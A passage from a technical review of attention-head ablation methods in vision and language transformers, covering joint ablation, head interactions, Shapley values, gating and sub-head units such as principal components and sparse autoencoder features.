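With 24 of its 144 heads left, the distilled ViT-Base lost 3.6 percentage points and the fine-tuned version lost 9.3, so recovery depends heavily on how the model is trained after the heads are removed.

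In all the ImageNet runs, the experimenters kept the weights of the attention heads fixed, because changing them usually made the results worse. The surviving heads therefore couldn't have learned to do the work of the missing ones, and the adaptation must have come from other parameters, such as those of the MLPs. The heads' outputs could still change, since the MLPs before them were now passing on different inputs.

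The accuracy tables don't include the same pruned models before retraining, so we can't tell how much performance retraining recovered and how much was never lost. The method also tries to remove heads that the model can do without, so the results provide little evidence about how well retraining would make up for removing a head that seems specialised.

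## What does removing several heads together reveal?

When heads duplicate one another, removing them one at a time can make a model seem to depend on fewer heads than it does. One expert using Li and colleagues' software for inspecting a ViT at first thought that only three heads mattered for one photograph. The paper calls this impression misleading, because the software removed heads one at a time and did not account for any dependence between them.

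### The interaction between two heads

Let $L(A)$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy the model loses without head A, and $L(A,B)$ the number it loses without both A and B. The interaction between the two heads is

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

Suppose A and B are exact duplicates. Removing either one costs 0 points and removing both costs 30, so the interaction is 30.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides those 30 points between the heads. A head's Shapley value is the extra loss from removing it, averaged over every possible order of removing the heads one by one. If A is removed first, the extra loss is 0 points, and if it is removed second, the extra loss is 30, so its value is 15. B's value is also 15. With only two heads, a head's Shapley value is the loss from removing it alone plus half the interaction.

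| Relation between A and B | $L(A)$ | $L(B)$ | $L(A,B)$ | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 and 15 |
| Separate contributions | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 and 20 |
| Useless without each other | 30 | 30 | 30 | −30 | 15 and 15 |
| A useful, B idle | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 and 0 |

The Shapley value can distinguish a head that duplicates another from an idle head, which removing one head at a time can't do. But it gives two duplicate heads the same score as two heads that are useless without each other, so it has to be read alongside the performance drop from removing each head alone.

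A positive interaction in accuracy doesn't prove duplication either. If the logit margin is 3.0 and each head adds 2.0 to it, removing one head leaves the answer right and removing both makes it wrong. The interaction is then as large as it can be when measured in correct answers, but zero when measured in the margin, because the two contributions add up. Lietzow and colleagues measured the joint effect of removing groups of heads by counting changed answers, so part of that effect may come from the threshold between right and wrong answers. It is safer to calculate interactions from margins.

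### Why the same sign can mean opposite things

Papers disagree about whether heads are redundant when removing them together lowers the model's score by less than the sum of their individual drops, or by more. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) removed each of the 15 possible pairs from a group of six heads in a transformer for particle physics. For one pair in the first layer, the individual drops added up to 2.244, but removing both heads lowered the score by 0.732. The paper calls this redundancy because the joint drop is smaller than the sum. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses the same rule.

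These two heads differ from the duplicates in the table, whose single losses are zero. At least one of them must have caused a loss of 1.122 or more when removed alone, so removing both did less harm than removing that one. Perhaps their outputs normally balance each other, and removing only one leaves the other uncorrected. A joint loss can also be smaller than the sum of the single losses because the model has little performance left to lose.

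The sign also flips if the experimenter adds heads instead of removing them. Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in language models in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, using the Harsanyi dividend from game theory. For two heads, it is the gain from having both, minus the gains from having each alone. They treated heads that share keys and values as one unit, which gave each layer eight units and 256 possible combinations. Most combinations had dividends near zero, a few had large positive ones, and some had negative ones. They interpret the negative dividends as competition.

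But duplicates also have a negative dividend. Starting from nothing, either copy alone gains 30 points and both together still gain 30. Subtracting the two single gains from the joint gain gives a dividend of 30 − 30 − 30 = −30. A negative value could mean that two heads interfere with each other, or only that the second adds nothing new. The gains of the single heads would distinguish these cases.

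Two effects can also cancel when they are combined into one score. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore scores each pair of heads separately for redundancy and for synergy, meaning a contribution that needs both heads. It covers all 45 pairs of ten GPT-2 heads involved in choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The most redundant pair scored 0.226 for redundancy and 0.000 for synergy, while the most synergistic pair scored 0.003 for redundancy and 0.383 for synergy. Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when tested alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

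### Too many pairs to test

Ablating each head of a ViT-Base separately takes 144 runs. Testing every pair takes 10,296, and testing every set of three takes 487,344. Running more tests also produces more false positives. Even if no pair interacted, a test at the 5 percent level would flag about 515 pairs.

Pairs aren't always enough, either. If three heads carry the same information, removing any two of them costs nothing. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks heads for pruning by an approximate Shapley value, which is a head's own score plus half of its interactions with every other head. With three copies of a 30-point signal, each head should get 10 points, but when the terms are losses from removal, this formula gives each of them zero. (The paper itself uses the entropy of attention patterns in place of losses, so its ranking doesn't measure what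 the model loses.)

An approach that takes less compute is to remove a random set of heads, measure the loss, and repeat this many times with different sets. Suppose each run removes a quarter of the heads, and A and B are the earlier duplicates. B is also missing in about a quarter of the runs that remove A, so removing A adds about 7.5 points to the loss on average, while removing an idle head adds nothing. Random joint ablation can therefore distinguish a duplicate from an idle head without anyone having to guess which heads duplicate each other.

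The method works less well when there are many copies. With five copies, the other four are all missing in only 1 in 256 runs, so the average effect falls to about 0.1 points. Removing three-quarters of the heads would raise it to about 9.5 points, but a model with so few heads left may already perform too badly to get any worse.

### Head attribution in vision-language models

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* uses random joint ablation to score each head. The experimenters asked ten models to name the main object in photographs where the model had already named it correctly. To ablate a head in the language-model part, they replaced the keys and values it reads from the image tokens with average ones, but the head could still read the text.

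Single removals had small effects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80 percent of the photographs, no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the difference in the answer's logit. The experimenters then removed many random sets of heads and fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The outcome $\pi$ is the answer's logit, rescaled so that it is 0 with every head ablated and 1 with none ablated. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is head $h$'s estimated contribution, averaged over many combinations of other heads.

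The regression explained more than 77 percent of the variance on average in every model, so adding up the heads' separate contributions predicts most of the effect of removing several together. The coefficients also stayed similar when the experimenters reworded the question. A head's coefficient had no clear relation to how much that head attended to the image.

Starting with every head ablated, they also restored heads, largest coefficients first, until the score passed 0.8. Then they started from the intact model and removed heads in the same order until the score fell below 0.2. The second procedure took many more heads than the first, and the gap grew with the size of the model. This result also points to redundancy, because if contributions only added up, both procedures would need the same number of heads to change the score by 0.8.

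Duplicate heads would produce this gap, since restoring one copy recovers the information but deleting the information requires removing every copy. Compensation by later heads would also produce it. The experimenters mention redundant heads as the likely reason, but they didn't freeze later heads to test whether compensation was responsible instead.

### Causal Head Gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, search for a useful set of heads directly instead of sampling sets at random. They worked with language models. Each head gets a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The gates are fitted by minimising

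$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The left-hand term is the model's ordinary prediction loss on the task. In the other term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that rises with the gate, clipped so that it can't outweigh the task. A positive $\lambda$ pushes every gate gently towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign, from a shared starting point, and compare the results:

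| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

A facilitating head stays on even when pushed towards off, because switching it off would worsen performance on the task, while an interfering head stays off even when pushed towards on, because switching it on would worsen performance. An irrelevant head switches on or off according to the direction of the push.

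A head labelled "irrelevant" may still do useful work, though. If two heads are duplicates and the fit pushes their gates downward, it can close one gate without hurting performance, but it must then keep the other open. One copy is then labelled irrelevant and the other facilitating, and small differences in the fitting determine which gets which label.

The results fit this account. Nam and colleagues tested four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fitting the gates from ten random starting points for each task. On a set of syntax tasks, an average of 63.0 percent of heads were irrelevant and 25.6 percent were facilitating. But only 0.7 to 1.5 percent of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in all ten fits, while 68 to 73 percent were facilitating in at least one. Different fits seem to find different sets of heads that can do the task.

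Mathematics was less flexible. There, 52.6 percent of heads were facilitating on average, and between 18 and 38 percent were facilitating in every fit.

A head that appears irrelevant in one fit could therefore be redundant, but it is more likely to be idle if it appears irrelevant in all ten. Some of the variation between fits may also be noise, which could make an idle head look useful in one of the ten.

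### Collaboration, interference and redundancy in CLIP

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, sort heads in the last four layers of CLIP image encoders by how they relate to each other. In their examples, collaborating heads attend to different parts of the same object, such as a dog's ears and eyes. Interfering heads attend to backgrounds, and redundant heads attend to the same regions as other heads.

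There is good evidence that some background heads are harmful. On the Waterbirds photographs, where some birds appear against the wrong background, removing these heads from ViT-B raised worst-group accuracy from 47.0 to 60.1 percent. Removing random heads gave an average of 49.9 percent over five draws, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Average accuracy also rose, from 76.6 to 83.3 percent, while random removal gave 76.2 percent.

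If removing several heads together improves performance, those heads are harmful as a group, but working out how they interact also requires the results of removing each one alone. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* includes both kinds of result for harmful CLIP heads, and removing them together improved retrieval more than removing them individually.

As evidence of redundancy, Lu and colleagues show attention maps before and after removing heads. The maps barely change when they remove the redundant heads, but change visibly when they remove the same number of random heads. Removing idle heads would also barely change the maps. If the removed heads were copies only of each other, removing them all should have destroyed the information they shared. The nearly unchanged maps therefore suggest either that some of the remaining heads also carry that information, or that the model wasn't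 using it.

### A quarter of the heads in four video models

Yang and colleagues ran the largest study of joint head removal in vision, testing four video encoders: V-JEPA, its successor V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2. The two VideoMAE models learn by reconstructing the hidden parts of a clip. Each encoder has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total.

Yang and colleagues used four tasks. Action covers ten kinds of action, such as throwing and folding, and Object covers nine activities involving instruments. The Direction task is to tell whether an object moves left or right, and the Outcome task is to tell whether an action succeeds. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features and retrained it after every removal, so the losses reflect only information that the new classifier couldn't recover.

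They removed a random 25 percent of the heads, which is 96 heads, replacing each head's output with its average over all training videos and token positions. They did this 3,000 times per model for Action, and 3,000 times again for Object. A head's importance is the average loss over the trials that removed it:

$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{n\,:\,h \in S_n} D(S_n)$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of heads removed in trial $n$, $D(S_n)$ is the drop in accuracy, and $N_h$ is the number of trials that removed head $h$, about 750. Every head's score includes the damage from removing 95 other heads, so only the differences between scores are informative.

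Yang and colleagues then ranked the heads by their importance for Action and removed the top or bottom quarter. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Quarter removed | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Top | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA | Bottom | +3.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | Top | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
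| VideoMAE | Bottom | +6.1 | −5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Top | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Bottom | +12.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE V2 | Top | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | Bottom | +8.6 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +3.2 |

The top quarter of heads matters for all four tasks, although the ranking comes from only one of them. When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for Object, the top quarter for Object shared between 34 and 57 heads with the top quarter for Action, compared with 24 expected by chance. Many of the important heads therefore seem to be general-purpose rather than specialised for actions.

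The gains from removing the bottom quarter are less certain. The Action gains are probably too high, because the same test videos were used to rank the heads and to measure the gain. The other tasks give a fairer estimate, but their test sets are small, so a gain of 2.5 points on Outcome is only seven videos out of 280.

Yang and colleagues could remove about half of V-JEPA's heads, starting from the least important, with little change on any task. To find out whether these heads carry anything useful, they kept only the least important half, and accuracy fell. They then trained only the MLPs for one pass through a large video dataset, using V-JEPA's original training objective and no labels. This recovered part of the lost accuracy on both Action and Object.

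The less important heads can therefore supply useful information if later steps adapt to it. But the original model may not have been using that information, because the MLPs may have learned to extract it only after the other heads were removed. The MLPs may also have taken over some of the missing heads' work.

How the MLPs process a head's output seems to matter in the intact model too. Yang and colleagues removed heads and measured how far each removal moved the tokens. Just after the attention step, this distance was almost unrelated to the head's importance rank (correlation −0.05). After the MLP in the same layer, the correlation was −0.21, negative because rank 1 is the most important head. That is still weak, so a large change in the tokens doesn't reliably indicate a large loss on the task.

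### Short-range heads that matter more as a group

Yang and colleagues also ranked V-JEPA's heads by the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. Removing the quarter of heads with the shortest average distance lowered Action accuracy by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 points for removing the quarter with the highest individual importance.

This couldn't happen if losses added up and the importance scores were exact, because removing the 96 most important heads would then do more damage than removing any other 96. So either the short-range heads interact, and removing them together does more damage than their separate scores predict, or the scores are too noisy to identify the most important heads.

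Noise could explain part of the difference. If the loss varied by 5 points from one random trial to the next, each head's average over 750 trials would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, which could be enough to change the order of heads with similar scores. But on Action, removing short-range heads also did more damage than removing the most important heads in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and about the same damage in VideoMAE, so an interaction seems more likely.

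Yang and colleagues suggest that short-range heads pass information across the image in several steps. To test this, they kept only the shorter-range half of the heads or only the longer-range half, slightly changed the central token, and measured the response at the edge of the image. The long-range half produced the stronger response in the early layers, but the short-range half did in later layers.

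A chain of steps alone doesn't explain the interaction, because removing any indispensable step should do a lot of damage by itself. The results make more sense if several heads can carry out each step. Removing a random quarter of the heads would then usually leave enough for every step, while removing the short-range heads together would leave some step with too few.

Much of what these heads do is also the same for every video. Yang and colleagues replaced the removed heads' attention weights with fixed averages that depended only on the distance and direction between two patches, then applied these to the current video's content. This recovered 56 percent of the loss from removing the short-range quarter of heads, 75 percent for the quarter with the shortest range in time, and 27 percent for the most important quarter. Many short-range heads therefore seem to act as local filters, which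 would make it easy for one to compensate for the loss of another.

### Does the chest X-ray model read the annotations?

The X-ray experiment in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* shows how a joint ablation can mislead. Hospitals often print patient identifiers or other labels on X-rays, and a classifier might learn to use these labels instead of the lungs. The experimenters looked for a head that responds to the labels, starting with a ViT-Base trained on ordinary photographs.

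On one X-ray, head 10 in layer 8 put 34.6 percent of the class token's attention on a single patch that contained printed text, while no other head's figure exceeded 12.4 percent. On 123 of 200 X-rays, it attended to the top-left corner at least twice as strongly as to the centre. The experimenters treat these 123 images as the annotated group, although they sorted the images by the head's attention rather than by checking each one for text.

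They then replaced the contents of the corner with realistic texture. The head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Its attention to the lungs rose by half in the annotated group and hardly changed in the rest. This is reasonable evidence that the head attends to the corner because of its contents.

For the ablations, the experimenters switched to an existing ViT trained to diagnose chest X-rays. As described earlier, removing the head changed 5.0 percent of this classifier's labels, and removing it with two others changed 10.0 percent. Neither removal affected annotated images more than unannotated ones. In another classifier, removing the single head changed only one label in 200. The experimenters conclude that the model encodes the annotations redundantly, in more heads than the three they found.

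The same results would follow if the classifier didn't use the annotations at all:

| How the classifier treats annotations | Extra label changes on annotated images when three heads go | Change in output when the annotation is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | No | No |
| Uses them only through the three heads | Yes | Yes |
| Uses them through these heads and others | Few or none | Yes |

The ablations count against the middle row but can't distinguish between the other two. Erasing the annotation from the image could, because that removes the information from every head at once. The experimenters had images with the annotation erased, but they report only how the head's attention changed, not what the classifier predicted. A change in its predictions would justify looking for other parts of the model that carry the information, while no change would mean that the classifier wasn't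 using the annotations, at least on these images.

The classifier may ignore them. It learned from a different collection of X-rays, so the labels printed on the test images may never have helped it. The experimenters also fine-tuned the original ViT on X-rays and found that the head still attended to the corner in 98.4 percent of the images where it had before. They take this as a sign that the shortcut is useful to the model. But a head would also keep attending to the same place if its output did not affect the predictions and training therefore left it unchanged.

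The choice of the other two heads weakens the joint test further. The experimenters chose them because their attention was unusually concentrated, and no test showed that they read annotations. Neither put more than 10 percent of its attention on any one patch. The paper also gives no results for removing either of them alone, so we can't calculate an interaction. If removing each one alone changed about 2.5 percent of labels, the three heads' separate effects would add up to the observed 10.0 percent. Removing three random heads from the same layers might also have changed as many labels.

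The ablations also do not rule out a modest effect. The figures for the two groups imply that removing three heads changed 12 of 123 labels on annotated images and 9 of 77 on the others. That makes 21 changes, although the overall figure of 10.0 percent implies 20. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a rate of change about 11 percentage points lower on annotated images to one 7 points higher.

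A better experiment would compare the classifier's margin after erasing the annotation with its margin after erasing an equally large patch elsewhere. Because the lungs may support the same diagnosis as the annotation, the experiment should also include X-rays of one disease with an annotation common to another pasted on. A classifier that relies on annotations should then move towards the wrong diagnosis.

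### Telling a redundant head from an idle one

Once it is clear that a model uses a feature, removing heads together can show whether a particular head helps to carry it. In the invented colour test, removing the redundant head alone lowered colour accuracy by 0.3 points, and removing the idle head alone lowered it by 0.2. Suppose another head, P, also seems to carry colour, and removing it alone lowers colour accuracy by 0.4 points. If removing P with the redundant head lowers it by 12.7 points, their interaction, the drop beyond the sum of their separate effects, is 12.0. If removing P with the idle head lowers it by 0.6 points, their interaction is zero. Shape accuracy should hardly change in either case, and random partners from P's layer should give interactions close to zero.

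The meaning of a large interaction depends on P's layer. If P is in the same layer as the redundant head, the removal can't change P's output, so P must have been carrying colour already. If P is in a later layer, it may have started carrying colour only after the removal. Freezing P at its output from the intact run, as in the tests for self-repair, would show whether it did.

Similar outputs can suggest which heads to remove together. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* compared the activations of all the heads in a ViT-Base and found that the most similar ones were mainly in the first two layers and the last three. But similarity alone doesn't show that heads are duplicates. The two heads in the particle-physics model also had very similar outputs, yet the losses from removing them didn't look like those of duplicates.

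It is hard to show that a head is idle, because a head that is still in place may duplicate it. Removing all the apparently idle heads at once is an efficient check. If they duplicate one another, performance will drop sharply, even though removing each one alone had almost no effect. If performance barely changes, the heads are either idle or duplicated by those that remain.

The least important half of V-JEPA's heads passed this check on four tasks. The next step would be to remove the more important heads one at a time, both with and without the less important half. If removing an important head lowers performance more when that half is missing, some of the apparently unimportant heads were backing it up.

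## Is the single head the right unit to test?

Removing several heads together can detect a feature that more than one of them carries, but it still removes each head whole. A model's features may not line up with the boundaries between heads. A head in ViT-Base can write to up to 64 independent directions in the residual stream, so it may use a few for colour and the rest for other things. Several heads can also write along the same colour direction.

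Suppose head A writes 3 units along a colour direction and 4 along a texture direction, while head B writes 3 units of colour and 2 units that encode the number of objects:

| Removed | Colour left | Texture left | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Head A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Head B | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The colour direction, in both heads | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Removing either head leaves half the colour signal in place and destroys a feature that has nothing to do with colour. A selectivity test might label A a texture head and B a counting head, and find no colour head at all. Yet colour is easy to locate in this model, because it lies along a single direction. To remove only that direction, the experimenter subtracts the image-specific part of each head's output along it:

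$$o' = o - \langle o - \mu,\, u \rangle\, u$$

Here $u$ is the colour direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the head's average output. This is mean ablation applied to one direction.

### Do contributions cluster by head?

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested whether head boundaries matter in a ViT-Base that classifies ImageNet photographs. For each token, a layer's heads pass 768 numbers, called channels, to the output matrix. The experimenters estimated each channel's contribution to the probability of the predicted class by moving from a baseline input to the actual image in ten steps. They multiplied the change in the channel at each step by the output's sensitivity to it, then added up the results across all the steps.

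They summed the contributions within each head, which gave 12 numbers per layer and image, and measured how unevenly these were distributed with the Hoyer sparsity index. For a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, the index is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 if all twelve heads contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. If six heads contribute equally and the other six contribute nothing, it is 0.41.

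For comparison, Melander and colleagues shuffled the 768 channels into twelve random groups and computed the index again. The real heads scored slightly higher than the random groups, but the difference was well within the variation from image to image. Individual channels had much sparser contributions, and their index sometimes exceeded 0.5. They conclude that heads are "minimally specialized" and that the channels that drive a prediction are scattered across heads.

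The random groups are the important control, because summing channels into groups can lower the index by itself. For example, if 48 channels contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index over all 768 channels is 0.78. The index over heads is then 0 if every head contains four of those 48 channels, and 1 if a single head contains them all. Real heads should therefore have scored far above random groups if the important channels clustered by head.

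The higher index for individual channels is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce. Rotating the 64 coordinates inside a head and undoing the rotation in its output matrix would change the sparsity across channels, but the head's net contribution and the model's output would stay exactly the same.

A bigger problem with using the index to measure specialisation is that it measures how concentrated the contributions are on a single image, whereas a specialist head has to do the same job across many images. If twelve heads each detect a different property of a strawberry and contribute equally to recognising it, the index is 0, although every head is a specialist. The index is 1 if one general-purpose head makes the entire contribution for every image.

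The small average difference could also be statistically reliable even if it is much smaller than the variation between images, because the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. It would still be small, so the result is good evidence that a few heads don't dominate each decision.

### Principal components inside a head

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* looks for specialisation in how a head's output varies between images. Its main tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the output varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on.

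The experimenters recorded the outputs of every head on 80,000 ImageNet photographs in large versions of five models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. In the first layers, the first principal component typically explained about half of a head's variance. In the last layers, it explained only about a tenth, and capturing 99 percent of the variance took about 60 of the 64 directions in most of the models. Using a method that allows for curved structure, the experimenters estimated that the head outputs in the last layer had between about 15 and 24 dimensions. The outputs of late heads are therefore low-dimensional only when curved structure is allowed for, so removing one or two components may leave much of a feature behind.

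To find out what the first component represents, the experimenters matched it to text descriptions and compared these with TextSpan's descriptions of the whole head. For the letter-reading head in layer 22 of OpenCLIP ViT-L, the two lists were almost the same, and their similarity was 4.9 standard deviations from the pool's average. The figure was 0.02 for a head in layer 20 with a scenery theme, and it exceeded 2 for 14 of the 64 heads. Some heads thus seem to hold their theme in a single direction, while others seem to spread it over several components.

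The same study allows a rough comparison between whole heads and their components. The experimenters first kept the direct contributions of only 5 percent of the heads, chosen for their accuracy on the task, and set everything else in the final sum to zero. In other tests, they kept everything and learned either one weight per head or one weight per principal component. These are some of the accuracies for OpenCLIP ViT-L, in percent:

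| Task | Original model | Random 5% of heads | Chosen 5% of heads | One weight per head | One weight per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 54 | 25 | 85 | 97 | 99 |
| House numbers | 41 | 24 | 53 | 70 | 85 |
| Traffic signs | 56 | 20 | 55 | 75 | 92 |
| Textures | 63 | 29 | 59 | 69 | 83 |
| Average of ten tasks | 70 | 33 | 73 | 84 | 91 |

A small set of whole heads did slightly better on average than the full model and far better than random heads, so head boundaries carry information about function. Weighting each head's principal components separately did better still, as we would expect if heads mix useful and unhelpful directions. But this required learning about 13,200 weights, compared with 384 for one weight per head. Showing that principal components are the right directions would require comparing them with the same number of random directions inside each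 head.

These results don't really conflict with those of Melander and colleagues. They concern different models, and a head can vary along a meaningful direction without dominating the prediction for any one image. The measurements also differ, since the component weights change only direct contributions, while the sparsity study includes effects through later layers. A direct comparison would remove each head of one model in turn, then remove random groups of 64 channels from the same layer. If real heads are better units than random groups, removing them should produce more selective losses of colour or shape.

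Unlike a random group, each head also has a single set of attention weights, so everything it carries to a token comes from the same patches in the same proportions. A claim about which patches a head attends to therefore applies to the whole head, whereas a feature such as redness may involve only one direction within it.

### Can a unit be selective but unimportant?

Researchers had a similar argument about individual units in older image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit preferred one class:

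$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the others. They then set units to zero one at a time. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing it (0.095). In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this effect came from the early layers.

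Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units could be misleading. The equivalent warning for heads is that a clear text label doesn't predict a large ablation effect. But Morcos and colleagues measured preference for classes, and said their results might not extend to features such as colour.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that measuring only overall accuracy had obscured the effects of removing single units. One unit in their network for recognising 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percent for youth hostels and 15 percent for bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percent. Removing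 a more selective unit tended to cause a larger loss in the class it affected most.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates such losses, just as picking the best of 144 heads exaggerates a gain. If an ablation changed 10 of the 200 answers in every class at random, the worst class would typically lose about 4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues used a better control, in which they rotated the layer's representation at random, removed one coordinate, and rotated it back. Removing these random directions damaged the worst class less than removing real units did, so the units were more than an arbitrary way of dividing up the layer.

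A sweep over heads can hide an effect confined to a few classes. If removing a head lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and doesn't change it on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The head would look unimportant in a typical results table. Reporting accuracy by class or feature would reveal the effect, provided the experimenter retests the affected classes on new images.

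Neither study shows whether a network has to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can't answer this, because it tests only what a trained network uses. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and sometimes do better without it. By the same reasoning, one trained model may depend on a colour head while another handles colour just as well without one.

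### The Donkey Kong transistor

An ablation can be highly selective and still suggest the wrong function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early games console, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped either one game or two.

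Transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of the circuit that adds numbers, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to interpret a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong as a Donkey Kong transistor. That transistor and another needed only for Space Invaders would even form a double dissociation, although neither is specialised for a game.

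Comparing image datasets can mislead in the same way as comparing games. If removing a head harms recognition of food but not of aircraft, the head might detect food, or it might detect round outlines, which are more useful for recognising plates than wings. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they had isolated one operation. Comparing pairs of images that differ only in colour comes closer to isolating one operation than comparing two datasets does. Unlike transistors, heads are trained, and training can spread one function over many of them, which makes it even less safe to infer a head's function from the name of a task.

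### Removing less than a head

One way to divide a head is to use its weights. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, combined each CLIP head's value and output matrices into one matrix and split it with singular value decomposition:

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term reads along one direction, $u_i$, and writes along another, $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. An experimenter can weaken or remove one term by lowering its $\sigma_i$, without changing the other 63 or the head's attention weights.

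Gentile and colleagues matched the writing directions to text. The strongest direction in one head of layer 23 matched phrases such as "scarlet reds", and the strongest in head 7 of layer 22 matched "late december" and "winterwear". *ResiDual* gives head 7 a seasons theme based on its outputs on photographs, so the weights and outputs agree here. Gentile and colleagues also report that changing individual terms can suppress chosen concepts and reduce reliance on misleading cues. But a large $\sigma_i$ shows only how strongly the head would pass on a signal, and ordinary photographs may rarely contain that signal.

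Another option is to ablate features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To ablate a feature, the experimenter sets it to zero, converts the remaining features back into an activation vector, and runs the rest of the model on it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on a vision transformer's residual stream. Removing a feature there can remove contributions from several heads at once, but it doesn't identify which heads supplied them.

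Melander and colleagues tested groups of channels in the attention layers of vision transformers. They trained an autoencoder on the channels' contributions, found the group most associated with a class, and removed the most prominent channels in that group. In the deepest layers of ViT-Base, this harmed the chosen class more than a randomly selected one. The selective damage reached roughly half the limit set by removing an entire attention layer, which lowers performance by only about 10 percent. Groups based on the channels' activity instead of their contributions had almost no selective effect. The researchers didn't compare this method with removing whole heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether channel groups or heads are the better unit to test.

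Autoencoder ablations need extra controls. The conversion back into an activation vector is imperfect, so it can change the model's answer even if no feature is removed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes two control runs, one with conversion alone and one that removes a random feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, adds the conversion error back in. Removing chosen sets of features then lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 points across 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. The experimenters compared these losses with those from removing random sets that were equally active.

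A feature's label can also be wrong. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) started with blank images and restored patches one by one to see what made a feature in CLIP active. Restoring the patches with the highest estimated causal influence first brought back the feature's activity much faster than starting with the patches where it had been most active. The bright spots on a feature map can therefore be as misleading as those on an attention map. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) instead changes a feature's strength and turns the result back into an image, so people can see what the change does.

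*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) stresses that even a correctly identified direction needs a causal test. Its measure, ablation specificity, divides the change in the target feature by the average change in all the other features. A value near 1 means the ablation changed the target about as much as it changed the other features on average.

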